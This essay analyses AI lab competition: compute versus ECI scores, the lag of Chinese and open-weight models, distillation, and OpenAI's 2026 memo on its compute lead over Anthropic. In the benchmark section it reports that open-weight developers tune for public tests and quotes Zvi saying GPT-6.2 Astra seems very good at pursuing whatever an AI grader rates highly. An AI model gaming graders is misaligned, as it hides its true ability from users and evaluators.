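**SpaceXAI** provides the best evidence that a company can use compute badly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 had about 7.6 times the training compute but scored 147.1 to GPT-5's 150.0. By the conversion used above, that much extra compute should have put Grok 4 about eight points ahead. The other inputs to Grok 4, such as data and training methods, were therefore worth about 11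 points less than OpenAI's, a gap equal to more than nine months of progress. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, but Grok 4 should have scored higher than GPT-5 even if it used only twice as much compute.

SpaceX later bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and *The Warring States Period* credits Cursor's data with helping make Grok 4.5 a strong model, though not quite a leading one. The essay argues that only companies with enough money can compete, and that the lead rotates among them. Google, Meta and SpaceX all have other businesses that can pay for repeated attempts. A single bad model is therefore weak evidence that such a company will stay behind, as Meta's year shows.

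Lack of focus is a weaker explanation than it seems. Second Thoughts describes OpenAI in 2025 as distracted by video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network. It reports a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Yet OpenAI held the ECI record for most of that time. Distraction may have done little harm to OpenAI's models, but it seems more likely that the ECI missed what insiders cared about. Their judgement was largely about coding agents, and Anthropic's models have tended to do better on coding than on the overall index.

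Research skill has the most support among these explanations, if it includes choosing data and training methods. It fits Grok 4's poor results for the compute used and Anthropic's lead over Meta in 2025. The accounts of morale and company culture may be true, but people wrote them after seeing which models disappointed, and could easily have written similar ones about OpenAI if it had fallen behind.

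### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Most Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the trained parameters. Nearly all of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so studies of open-weight models also provide a good deal of evidence about Chinese models, and vice versa.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind on the ECI by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials.

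The 5% rule favors the follower, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), or almost seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. GLM-5.2, for example, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 152.7, a level the frontier had passed seven months earlier when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

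In cyber tests, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on *cyber ranges*, which are longer exercises in simulated networks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 four months before GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seven months before it. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models had gained some ground. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro also matched older closed systems in these tests.

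In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. CAISI doesn't express this gap in months.

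| Estimate | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 5% rule | Open-weight models on the ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, higher score required | Open-weight models on the ECI | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Eight points at 14 points a year (arithmetic) | Open-weight models on the ECI | January–May 2026 | 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 in cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
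| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 in cyber | Mid-2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | Open-weight models in cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Second Thoughts, judgement | Chinese models in real use | Spring 2026 | about 8 months |

Most of these figures support a lag of six or seven months. The four-month figures depend either on a lenient rule or on the kind of task where the follower does best.

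### Predicting the lag from compute

Epoch AI's estimates of compute by user cover only the five US developers, so figures for Chinese developers rely on rougher evidence. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 1 million H100e, while OpenAI alone had 1.74 million. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That would be roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H100e, depending on how much of Colossus 2 was running. China's six leading AI firms are also short of money, earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

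Z.ai is the best test case because it makes the leading open-weight models and its compute spending is public. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on research compute, and OpenAI spent about 22 times as much. Converting these ratios into months with the lead-time formula requires an assumption about how fast Z.ai's compute grows. The table assumes 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate of the world's total compute.

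| Yearly fall in compute needed from better algorithms | Predicted lag behind Anthropic | Predicted lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 31 months |
| 3-fold | 13 months | 16 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

Compute alone predicts a lag of two years or more, but the observed lag is six or seven months. The prediction is still too long with middling estimates of algorithmic progress. A seven-month lag would require the compute needed for a given capability to fall about 19-fold a year if Anthropic is the leader, or 60-fold if OpenAI is. Those rates are close to the MIRI post's two estimates for catch-up progress, 16 and 60.

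The ratio of 11 or 22 is uncertain, though. It compares spending in 2025, and Chinese developers may pay more or less than US ones for the same compute. It also relies on Z.ai's spending in the first half of that year, and *The Warring States Period* reports that the company later raised $4 billion from a share sale. If Z.ai's compute had grown to a fifth of Anthropic's research compute by the time it trained GLM-5.2, a 10-fold yearly fall would predict a lag of between five and six months.

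Training runs offer a more direct check. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, nearly the same as GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, 6.8 times fewer than GPT-5. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same score would fall 15-fold in a year, which again agrees with the MIRI post's median.

Comparing a single pair of models can be badly misleading, however. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later a new version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.0 with about an eighth of the compute. By the same calculation, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall nearly 4,000-fold a year, which is implausible. DeepSeek probably already got more out of its training compute than Anthropic did, or had help that its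 compute total doesn't include.

### Distillation and other ways to follow cheaply

The most discussed kind of help is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. It saves compute because the follower uses the results of computation the leader has already done. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer may have to generate thousands of failed attempts to find a few good solutions to a difficult problem. A follower that can get a good solution from the leader's model with one query doesn't have to generate those failures, and estimates of the follower's training compute don't include the leader's computation.

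Second Thoughts says that Chinese developers "appear to be substantially drafting off" US models, either by using them to generate training data or by concentrating on areas where US models have already succeeded. It suggests that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

The leading companies expect others to try to distill their models. Anthropic's Claude Code secretly transmitted users' time zones as part of an effort to stop Chinese labs from distilling the company's models, according to *The Warring States Period*. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the company's safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. We can't infer from these measures how many months a lab gains by distilling a competitor's model.

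If followers rely heavily on distillation, the lag depends less on their compute than it does in the formula. A follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect its answers, train on them and test the result, which takes some months however many chips the follower has. It also can't copy a model that the leader keeps in-house. Distillation would therefore let a company with less compute stay fairly close to the leader, but would do little to help it overtake.

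In April 2026, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek released models within 17 days of one another, and their scores ranged only from 149.7 to 151.4. Alibaba is a technology giant and Moonshot is a start-up, so they probably had very different amounts of compute. If compute determined the lag, their scores would probably be further apart.

Shared methods could also produce this bunching. Second Thoughts notes that Chinese developers publish papers on many of their advances, while the leading US labs now rarely do. Each Chinese developer can therefore learn from the others without repeating their experiments. US labs can read the same papers, so publication helps Chinese developers keep up with one another more than it helps them gain on OpenAI.

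Benchmark-focused training makes the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. The true lag would then be longer than the lag measured with the ECI, and Epoch AI adds that it may be even longer because closed labs don't always release their best models. Second Thoughts makes an allowance of this kind in its estimate of about eight months, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the number.

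The leading US companies do this too. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, and that most user feedback was negative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one, which probably exaggerates Astra's cost advantage, and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Artificial Analysis has responded to the general problem by raising the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45%.

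### What five companies can show

Compute does not by itself produce the best model, since Grok 4 lost to a model trained with far less compute and Meta's lab lost to Anthropic. But it is hard to argue that compute is irrelevant, because the compute ranking closely matched the scores in June 2026 and no company outside the top three has ever held the record.

It is much harder to estimate how many ECI points a given amount of compute is worth, because five companies are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of other advantages that come with it. OpenAI had the most chips, but it also had an early start, famous products and its pick of researchers. Its 590 days at the top are limited evidence because they come from about ten models that it built in succession, each starting from what it had learned on the last. An early advantage in research could produce a run that long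 just as well as an advantage in chips.

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In June 2026, the order by model quality matched the order by compute, except that two developers had swapped places. A comparison in early March would have put Google within three points of the lead, and one in the autumn, using the Artificial Analysis index, might have put it first. Anyone who chooses the date after seeing the scores can therefore make the match look better or worse.

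A real experiment would change one company's compute and nothing else. SpaceX's decision to rent chips to Anthropic comes fairly close, but Anthropic was growing so fast from other sources that the effect on Claude would be hard to isolate. US export controls are probably a better case, because they restrict the chips Chinese developers can buy for reasons that have little to do with how good those developers are. Second Thoughts considers DeepSeek's work top-notch but finds that the chip shortage hampers it. The controls don't isolate compute perfectly either, since Chinese developers also have less access to US investors. But several skilled Chinese teams, all short of chips, have stayed about half a year behind, and none has taken the record. If skill and copying were enough to make up for scarce compute, at least one should have done so by now.

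## Testing the claim that a rival cannot keep pace

Several Chinese teams have stayed about half a year behind the leaders with far fewer chips, so a shortage of compute does not by itself push a follower out of the race. A developer that promises investors a lasting lead therefore has to show both that it has the most chips today and that its rivals will not get enough later. OpenAI made that claim about Anthropic in April 2026, and enough has happened since to test most of it.

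### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's reply

On 8 April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which taekim reported in the most detail. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI forecast that its own capacity would reach the low double digits in GW. Quartz reported that this would happen within a year, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gave the date as 2027. OpenAI planned to have 30 GW by 2030 and called its ramp "materially ahead and widening".

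OpenAI had an interest in making its heavy spending look like foresight when it told investors it had a computing advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, was gaining ground and was considering a share sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI was also heading for a share sale, but its share of US companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50% to 27% while Anthropic's had risen to 40%, and critics had called its data-centre plans too expensive. OpenAI's numbers may still be right, but investors were getting both companies' figures from it.

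In the memo, OpenAI also responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in December that some unnamed competitors were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's caution now looked more like a failure to foresee demand.

Anthropic did not publicly dispute OpenAI's gigawatt figures. It referred reporters to a statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027, which he called "our most significant compute commitment to date". Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, quotes Anthropic describing the deal as part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". The reply was weak because OpenAI may well have counted the deal already. The deal had become public earlier that week, and OpenAI had already estimated that Anthropic would add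 about 4 GW in 2027.

A better reply would have been to ask what "widening" meant. In 2025, OpenAI had 1.36 times as much capacity as Anthropic. If Anthropic reaches 8 GW, OpenAI needs 10.9 GW to keep that ratio. At 10 GW, which also counts as low double digits, OpenAI's lead would grow from 0.5 GW to 2 GW, but the ratio would shrink to 1.25.

Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example of what OpenAI might have meant, which is 1.6 times Anthropic's 7.5 GW. Anthropic's power would be growing about 2.3-fold a year, so OpenAI's lead time would rise from a little over four months to nearly seven, which is a real advantage but not enough to decide the race.

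OpenAI's lead will last only if Anthropic keeps to the plans OpenAI assumed it would follow, cannot raise the money for bigger ones, and finds that companies with spare chips refuse to rent to it. OpenAI also has to build on time and turn its extra compute into better models or more sales.

### Anthropic's plans did not stay fixed

OpenAI had good grounds for thinking that Anthropic planned to spend less. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that the two companies' spending plans diverged and that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028. According to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic told investors in December 2025 that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029.

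Those plans were soon out of date. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures from April that projected the two companies would spend nearly $65 billion combined in 2026. OpenAI's president put his company's share at $50 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had already spent about $19 billion.

Anthropic signed the largest new contract within two weeks of the memo, agreeing to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon. Amazon also invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) read the deal as a sign that Anthropic would now compete on infrastructure as well.

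The table lists Anthropic's main deals. The first column of dollar figures comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The second comes from the later version, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

| Supplier | Capacity announced | Payment period | Draft | Later version | Exit terms |
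|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to 1 million TPUs (October 2025); about 3.5 GW with Broadcom (April 2026) | April 2026 – July 2033 | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW (April 2026) | May 2026 – April 2036 | $110 billion | $110 billion | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | About 1 GW (November 2025) | November 2026 – May 2033 | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | None, unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
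| SpaceX | 300 MW at Colossus 1 (May 2026), later more | To 2029 | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| Broadcom | Equipment leases | – | $161.2 billion | – | None, except after a default |

If both versions count the same things, Anthropic added about $60 billion with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX within weeks. It also ordered 2 GW of AMD chips in July and signed contracts worth $80 billion with the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale in August.

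In early September, The Information added up Anthropic's publicly announced deals. According to 龙's summary, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW since October 2025, on top of the 1 to 2 GW it already had. Amazon and Google accounted for 11 GW of the new capacity. About 7.8 GW, or just over half, came from deals made after OpenAI's memo. Anthropic's contracts still fell well short of the 30 GW that OpenAI was targeting by 2030, but OpenAI had not signed for all of that capacity. In April, OpenAI had identified just over 8 GW, and a source told taekim that the company could see where another 14 GW would come from.

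Much of this capacity will arrive too late to affect the comparison in the memo. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report on the prospectus, $417 billion of the agreements begin in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 to $150 billion is for capacity that will not be available until 2028 to 2031. Even the agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 can take years to deliver in full.

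The reported totals for Anthropic's computing deals range from $518 billion to $895 billion, but they measure different things. Reuters's total covers six partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that Anthropic can still avoid. The highest figure covers contracts that run to 2045. Anthropic redacted its own total in the public filing.

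Actual spending is better evidence that Anthropic changed course. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Growth sped up within 2026, with spending nearly tripling from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Some of that increase paid for higher prices, so the amount of compute must have grown more slowly than spending.

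### Lenders and suppliers put up the money

In April it was reasonable to doubt that Anthropic would find the money. At the end of 2025 it was earning less than $9 billion a year, while a single gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions to build and equip. Epoch AI studied one of Anthropic's projects to see who paid for it.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly all of that sum to loans taken out by other companies: $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for five sites that can power 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Lenders agreed to much of this borrowing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were not simply reacting to its success.

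The TPU loan works like this:

1. Investors led by the private-equity firm Apollo lend money to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loan.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

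Broadcom accepts this risk because it helps Google design the TPUs and profits when someone buys them. The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027.

The interest rates on the debt indicate how much Broadcom's backing is worth. Broadcom backs the largest part, $24 billion, which carries 5.75% interest. The last $4.5 billion has no such backing and carries 8.5%. At the higher rate, Anthropic would have owed about $660 million more each year on the $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of the backing, because the lenders of the last $4.5 billion are also repaid only after the others.

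The data centres use a similar arrangement. A developer borrows against the rent that Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, will pay once a building is ready. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt for Lake Mariner, the 378 MW site that the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf is developing, still carries 7.75% interest, probably because construction can run late.

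Together the two sets of loans come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. To grow from 1.4 GW to 7 GW at that price, Anthropic and its suppliers would need about $250 billion, which is more than Anthropic has ever raised. Anthropic therefore relies on others to borrow, and in this case two much larger companies, including its competitor Google, were willing to back the loans.

Anthropic could also pay a good deal itself. Zvi points out that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. The Indian Express reported that it raised another $63 billion of debt in one week that autumn.

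Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. One project is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and lenders could become less willing to lend. In early November 2026, fears of new restrictions on data centres cut the value of US shares by about $2.5 trillion in a day, and investors were questioning whether Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. But the memo's assumption was about Anthropic in particular, which did get the money.

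### Competitors rented chips to it

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned in the spring that Anthropic might end up with lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply, Axios reported. A month after the memo, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose AI lab competes with Anthropic. The contract gave Anthropic 300 MW within about a month, according to the news page *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*. Building a new campus of that size would have taken far longer.

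Anthropic paid a high price for the speed. The original agreement cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If that fee covered only the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1, the price would be about $6.20 per H100e-hour, almost four times what OpenAI seems to have paid at the end of 2025. The fee probably also covered part of Colossus 2, but even with twice as many chips, the price would be about $3.10 per H100e-hour.

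Other competitors besides SpaceX were willing to sell. Amazon has promised 2 GW to OpenAI and up to 5 GW to Anthropic. Microsoft built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models. It also sells to Anthropic, so it gains whichever of them pulls ahead, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). A company that owns data centres has little reason to turn away a customer who signs for ten years and pays whether or not it uses the chips. SpaceX may have had a further reason, since its own models were behind and would have brought in far less money.

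Anthropic also went to companies not usually thought of as AI suppliers, such as former bitcoin miners. Parekh describes how these companies control sites with grid connections, including old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen plants. Anthropic began to consider sites of 200 MW, less than it had originally wanted, and later some as small as 50 MW.

But a developer can lose compute it rents. According to 龙, either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could take the chips back for its own lab during 2027, once the fixed periods run out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have firmer commitments, but Anthropic warned investors that all three also compete with it and that their interests may not fully match its own.

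### OpenAI's own construction

To reach the low double digits of gigawatts forecast for 2027, OpenAI would also have to build fast. If its capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 12 GW at the end of 2027, it would have about 4.8 GW at the end of 2026, slightly less than the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expected. It would then have to add about 7 GW in 2027, nearly four times its total capacity at the end of 2025.

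OpenAI announced in the spring that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that this includes contracted capacity, 3 GW of which OpenAI had added in the previous 90 days. The contracts make 12 GW possible in principle, but it is unclear how much of it will be running before 2028.

| Site | Planned size | Reported state |
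|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings open in March 2026, the rest due that year; no expansion to 2 GW |
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | Possible delay of one or two years |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | About 8 GW of IT power | In stages through 2032 |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 GW of electricity | In stages from 2028 to 2032 |
| United Kingdom | – | On hold since April 2026 |
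| Norway | – | Cancelled |

Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans for the larger Abilene campus in March after disagreements over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. An OpenAI executive quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* said the company had put the extra capacity elsewhere. If that is true, the cancellation delayed OpenAI's compute but did not reduce it. Oracle's wider programme to build 4.5 GW for OpenAI continued.

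The delays elsewhere are harder to discount. In December 2025 Oracle moved the completion of some OpenAI data centres from 2027 to 2028, mostly because it lacked workers and materials, according to Perfil's *Oracle Corp. aplazó las fechas de finalización de los centros de datos*. SemiAnalysis expects Project Jupiter to run late because of trouble getting gas to the site's fuel cells, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). If OpenAI was counting on all of Jupiter for 2027, the site would be a fifth of a 12 GW plan. In August OpenAI also had to delay a $20 billion data centre near the Georgia coast, according to Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026).

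Some of these problems result from the decision to build very large sites with their own power plants. Waiting times for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, so OpenAI's partners ordered gas turbines instead. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* finds that this has not made the sites faster or cheaper to build than competitors' sites.

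Politics became a further obstacle in November, when candidates who wanted limits on data centres won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The governor-elect of Texas had called for an immediate halt to new data centres. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's managers then discussed lowering their expectations for 2027 but had decided nothing. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry* that some projects might run late, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, promised to press ahead.

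The largest sites in the table matter little for 2027. The Ohio site is due in stages over six years, and the Georgia site will supply nothing before 2028. OpenAI's operating capacity at the end of 2027 depends more on Abilene, Oracle's other sites and what it rents from cloud companies. OpenAI has published no total for 2026, so outsiders can see delays at individual sites but can't tell whether the company is behind overall.

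OpenAI's plans have also changed. Early in 2026 it cut its long-term spending target from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion (Tangermann, *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*). By July an investor presentation put the compute bill at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A comparison that assumes either company will follow its current plan is therefore weak.

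Anthropic faces many of the same obstacles. At its site in upstate New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium and paid extra for workers from other regions. Anthropic has more suppliers and smaller sites than OpenAI, which may limit the damage from any one delay. It is also looking for land in Texas.

### Whether the compute turned into sales

OpenAI was right that a shortage of compute would hurt Anthropic. In the spring, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic reduced its limits at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own. Anthropic also restricted free use and raised some prices. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, called compute "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that future demand for advanced AI would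 probably exceed supply, mainly for lack of compute. Once it had Colossus 1, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, which suggests that a shortage of chips had kept them low.

Parekh illustrates what the shortage cost with a new campus in Louisiana that will provide 245 MW of usable power. Investors and analysts estimate that if Anthropic used all of it to serve customers, it would bring in at least $1.3 billion a month, while leasing the chips might cost about $200 million. Each month without such a site is therefore very expensive, at least as long as customers are waiting.

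Anthropic grew despite the shortage. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of almost 150%, while its compute spending rose by about 65%. OpenAI had more compute but less revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

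The pattern changed in the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute spending rose by nearly 80% but its revenue rose by only 45%, to $16.8 billion. If a shortage of chips had been the only limit on revenue, revenue should have grown faster than that, unless most of the new capacity went to research. Zvi's explanation is instead that many users disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people.

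OpenAI did better in those months. Friar said its business grew 70% in the third quarter and demand from companies doubled, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. If she meant revenue, OpenAI added about $4 billion to reach $10 billion. Anthropic added about $5 billion, so the dollar gap widened slightly even though OpenAI grew faster in percentage terms.

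This recovery is the best evidence for the memo's claim that compute brings in sales, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have won customers because it had chips to serve them, because Astra was a better model, or because Anthropic had a bad summer. More compute may also have helped produce Astra. But Astra was only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and by late October Zvi thought Anthropic had the best model again.

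Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more careful version of the argument in June. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he suggests that the lab with the most compute will win if the leading labs' models keep improving at about the same pace, because customers choosing between equal models would go to whichever lab can serve them without limits or queues. This is plausible, but it omits the claim that more compute makes OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's, and OpenAI would still be vulnerable whenever a rival's model is clearly better.

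### How much of the memo still stands

The assumptions about money and renting proved wrong. Anthropic found lenders, and a direct competitor rented it an entire data centre within weeks. Anthropic also abandoned the cautious plans that OpenAI had mocked.

OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity may still be right. The best-known projections, 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027, are well above the 3 to 4 GW and 7 to 8 GW in OpenAI's memo. But they are one outsider's projections. Parekh took them from The Information, and they originally come from *Measured AI*, a newsletter about data-centre construction. The series begins with 1.4 GW for 2025, the same figure as in the memo.

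The Indian Express reported lower figures from two people who know Anthropic's plans. They expected the company to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and said it aimed to double that in 2027. Both figures are within the ranges OpenAI gave its investors in April.

The two sets of figures may describe the same data centres, with one counting all the power drawn and the other only the usable power. The Louisiana campus draws 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable power, a ratio of about 1.35. Dividing 5 GW and 9.5 GW by 1.35 gives 3.7 GW and 7.0 GW, almost exactly what the two insiders reported. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is correct, comparing Anthropic's 9.5 GW with an OpenAI forecast that excludes cooling makes Anthropic look about a third larger than it is.

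Anthropic could sign so many contracts and still end up where OpenAI expected, probably because large sites take years to build. Most of what a company signs for in the summer of 2026 cannot be running by the end of 2027. Leases on existing chips are the exception, but Colossus 1 was only 0.3 GW. The new contracts cast more doubt on the memo's forecast for 2028 and later than on its forecast for 2027.

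It won't be clear until the end of 2027 whether OpenAI's lead is widening. To keep its 2025 ratio of 1.36 to Anthropic's capacity, OpenAI will need about 9.5 GW if Anthropic has 7 GW, and about 12.9 GW if Anthropic has 9.5 GW measured the same way. Delays at a few of either company's sites could change the result. The effect on sales will take at least as long to judge, because one good quarter for OpenAI after two very good ones for Anthropic doesn't establish a trend.

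### A checklist for similar claims

1. **Find out who produced the numbers.** If a company estimated its rival's compute, look for a second source that did not start from that estimate.
2. **Check the unit.** Make sure that both figures cover the same equipment, either with cooling or without it, on the same date.
3. **Work out the ratio and the months of lead.** A gap in gigawatts can grow while both of these shrink.
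4. **Separate signed capacity from running capacity.** Count only what each company can switch on before the date in the claim.
5. **Look at the follower's backers as well as its cash.** A supplier that wants to sell chips may guarantee the loans.
6. **Ask who has chips to spare.** Include direct competitors, and check which side can cancel the lease and when.
7. **Apply the same doubts to the company making the claim.** Go through its sites one by one and note which have already slipped.
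8. **Look at what the last big increase in compute achieved.** If sales or model scores barely moved, something else was probably holding the company back.

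## Scoring published forecasts

Nobody can settle the claims in OpenAI's memo until the end of 2027, but several older forecasts include dates that have already passed. Some cover how much compute developers will have, and others cover which developer will be ahead. A forecaster can easily be right about one and wrong about the other, so the two kinds need separate scores.

### Rules for scoring

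Before checking how a forecast turned out, a scorer should write down its exact wording, its date, any probability the forecaster gave, and the source that will settle it. The probability matters because the usual way to grade a forecast, the Brier score, depends on it:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.01 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who only calls something "plausible" could have meant any of these probabilities, so the forecast can't be scored.

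Many compute forecasts are single numbers with no range. Allowing an error of about a quarter either way seems fair for these, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute runs from 28% below its median to 25% above. A forecast that isn't due yet can be described as on or off pace, but it shouldn't be scored as right or wrong.

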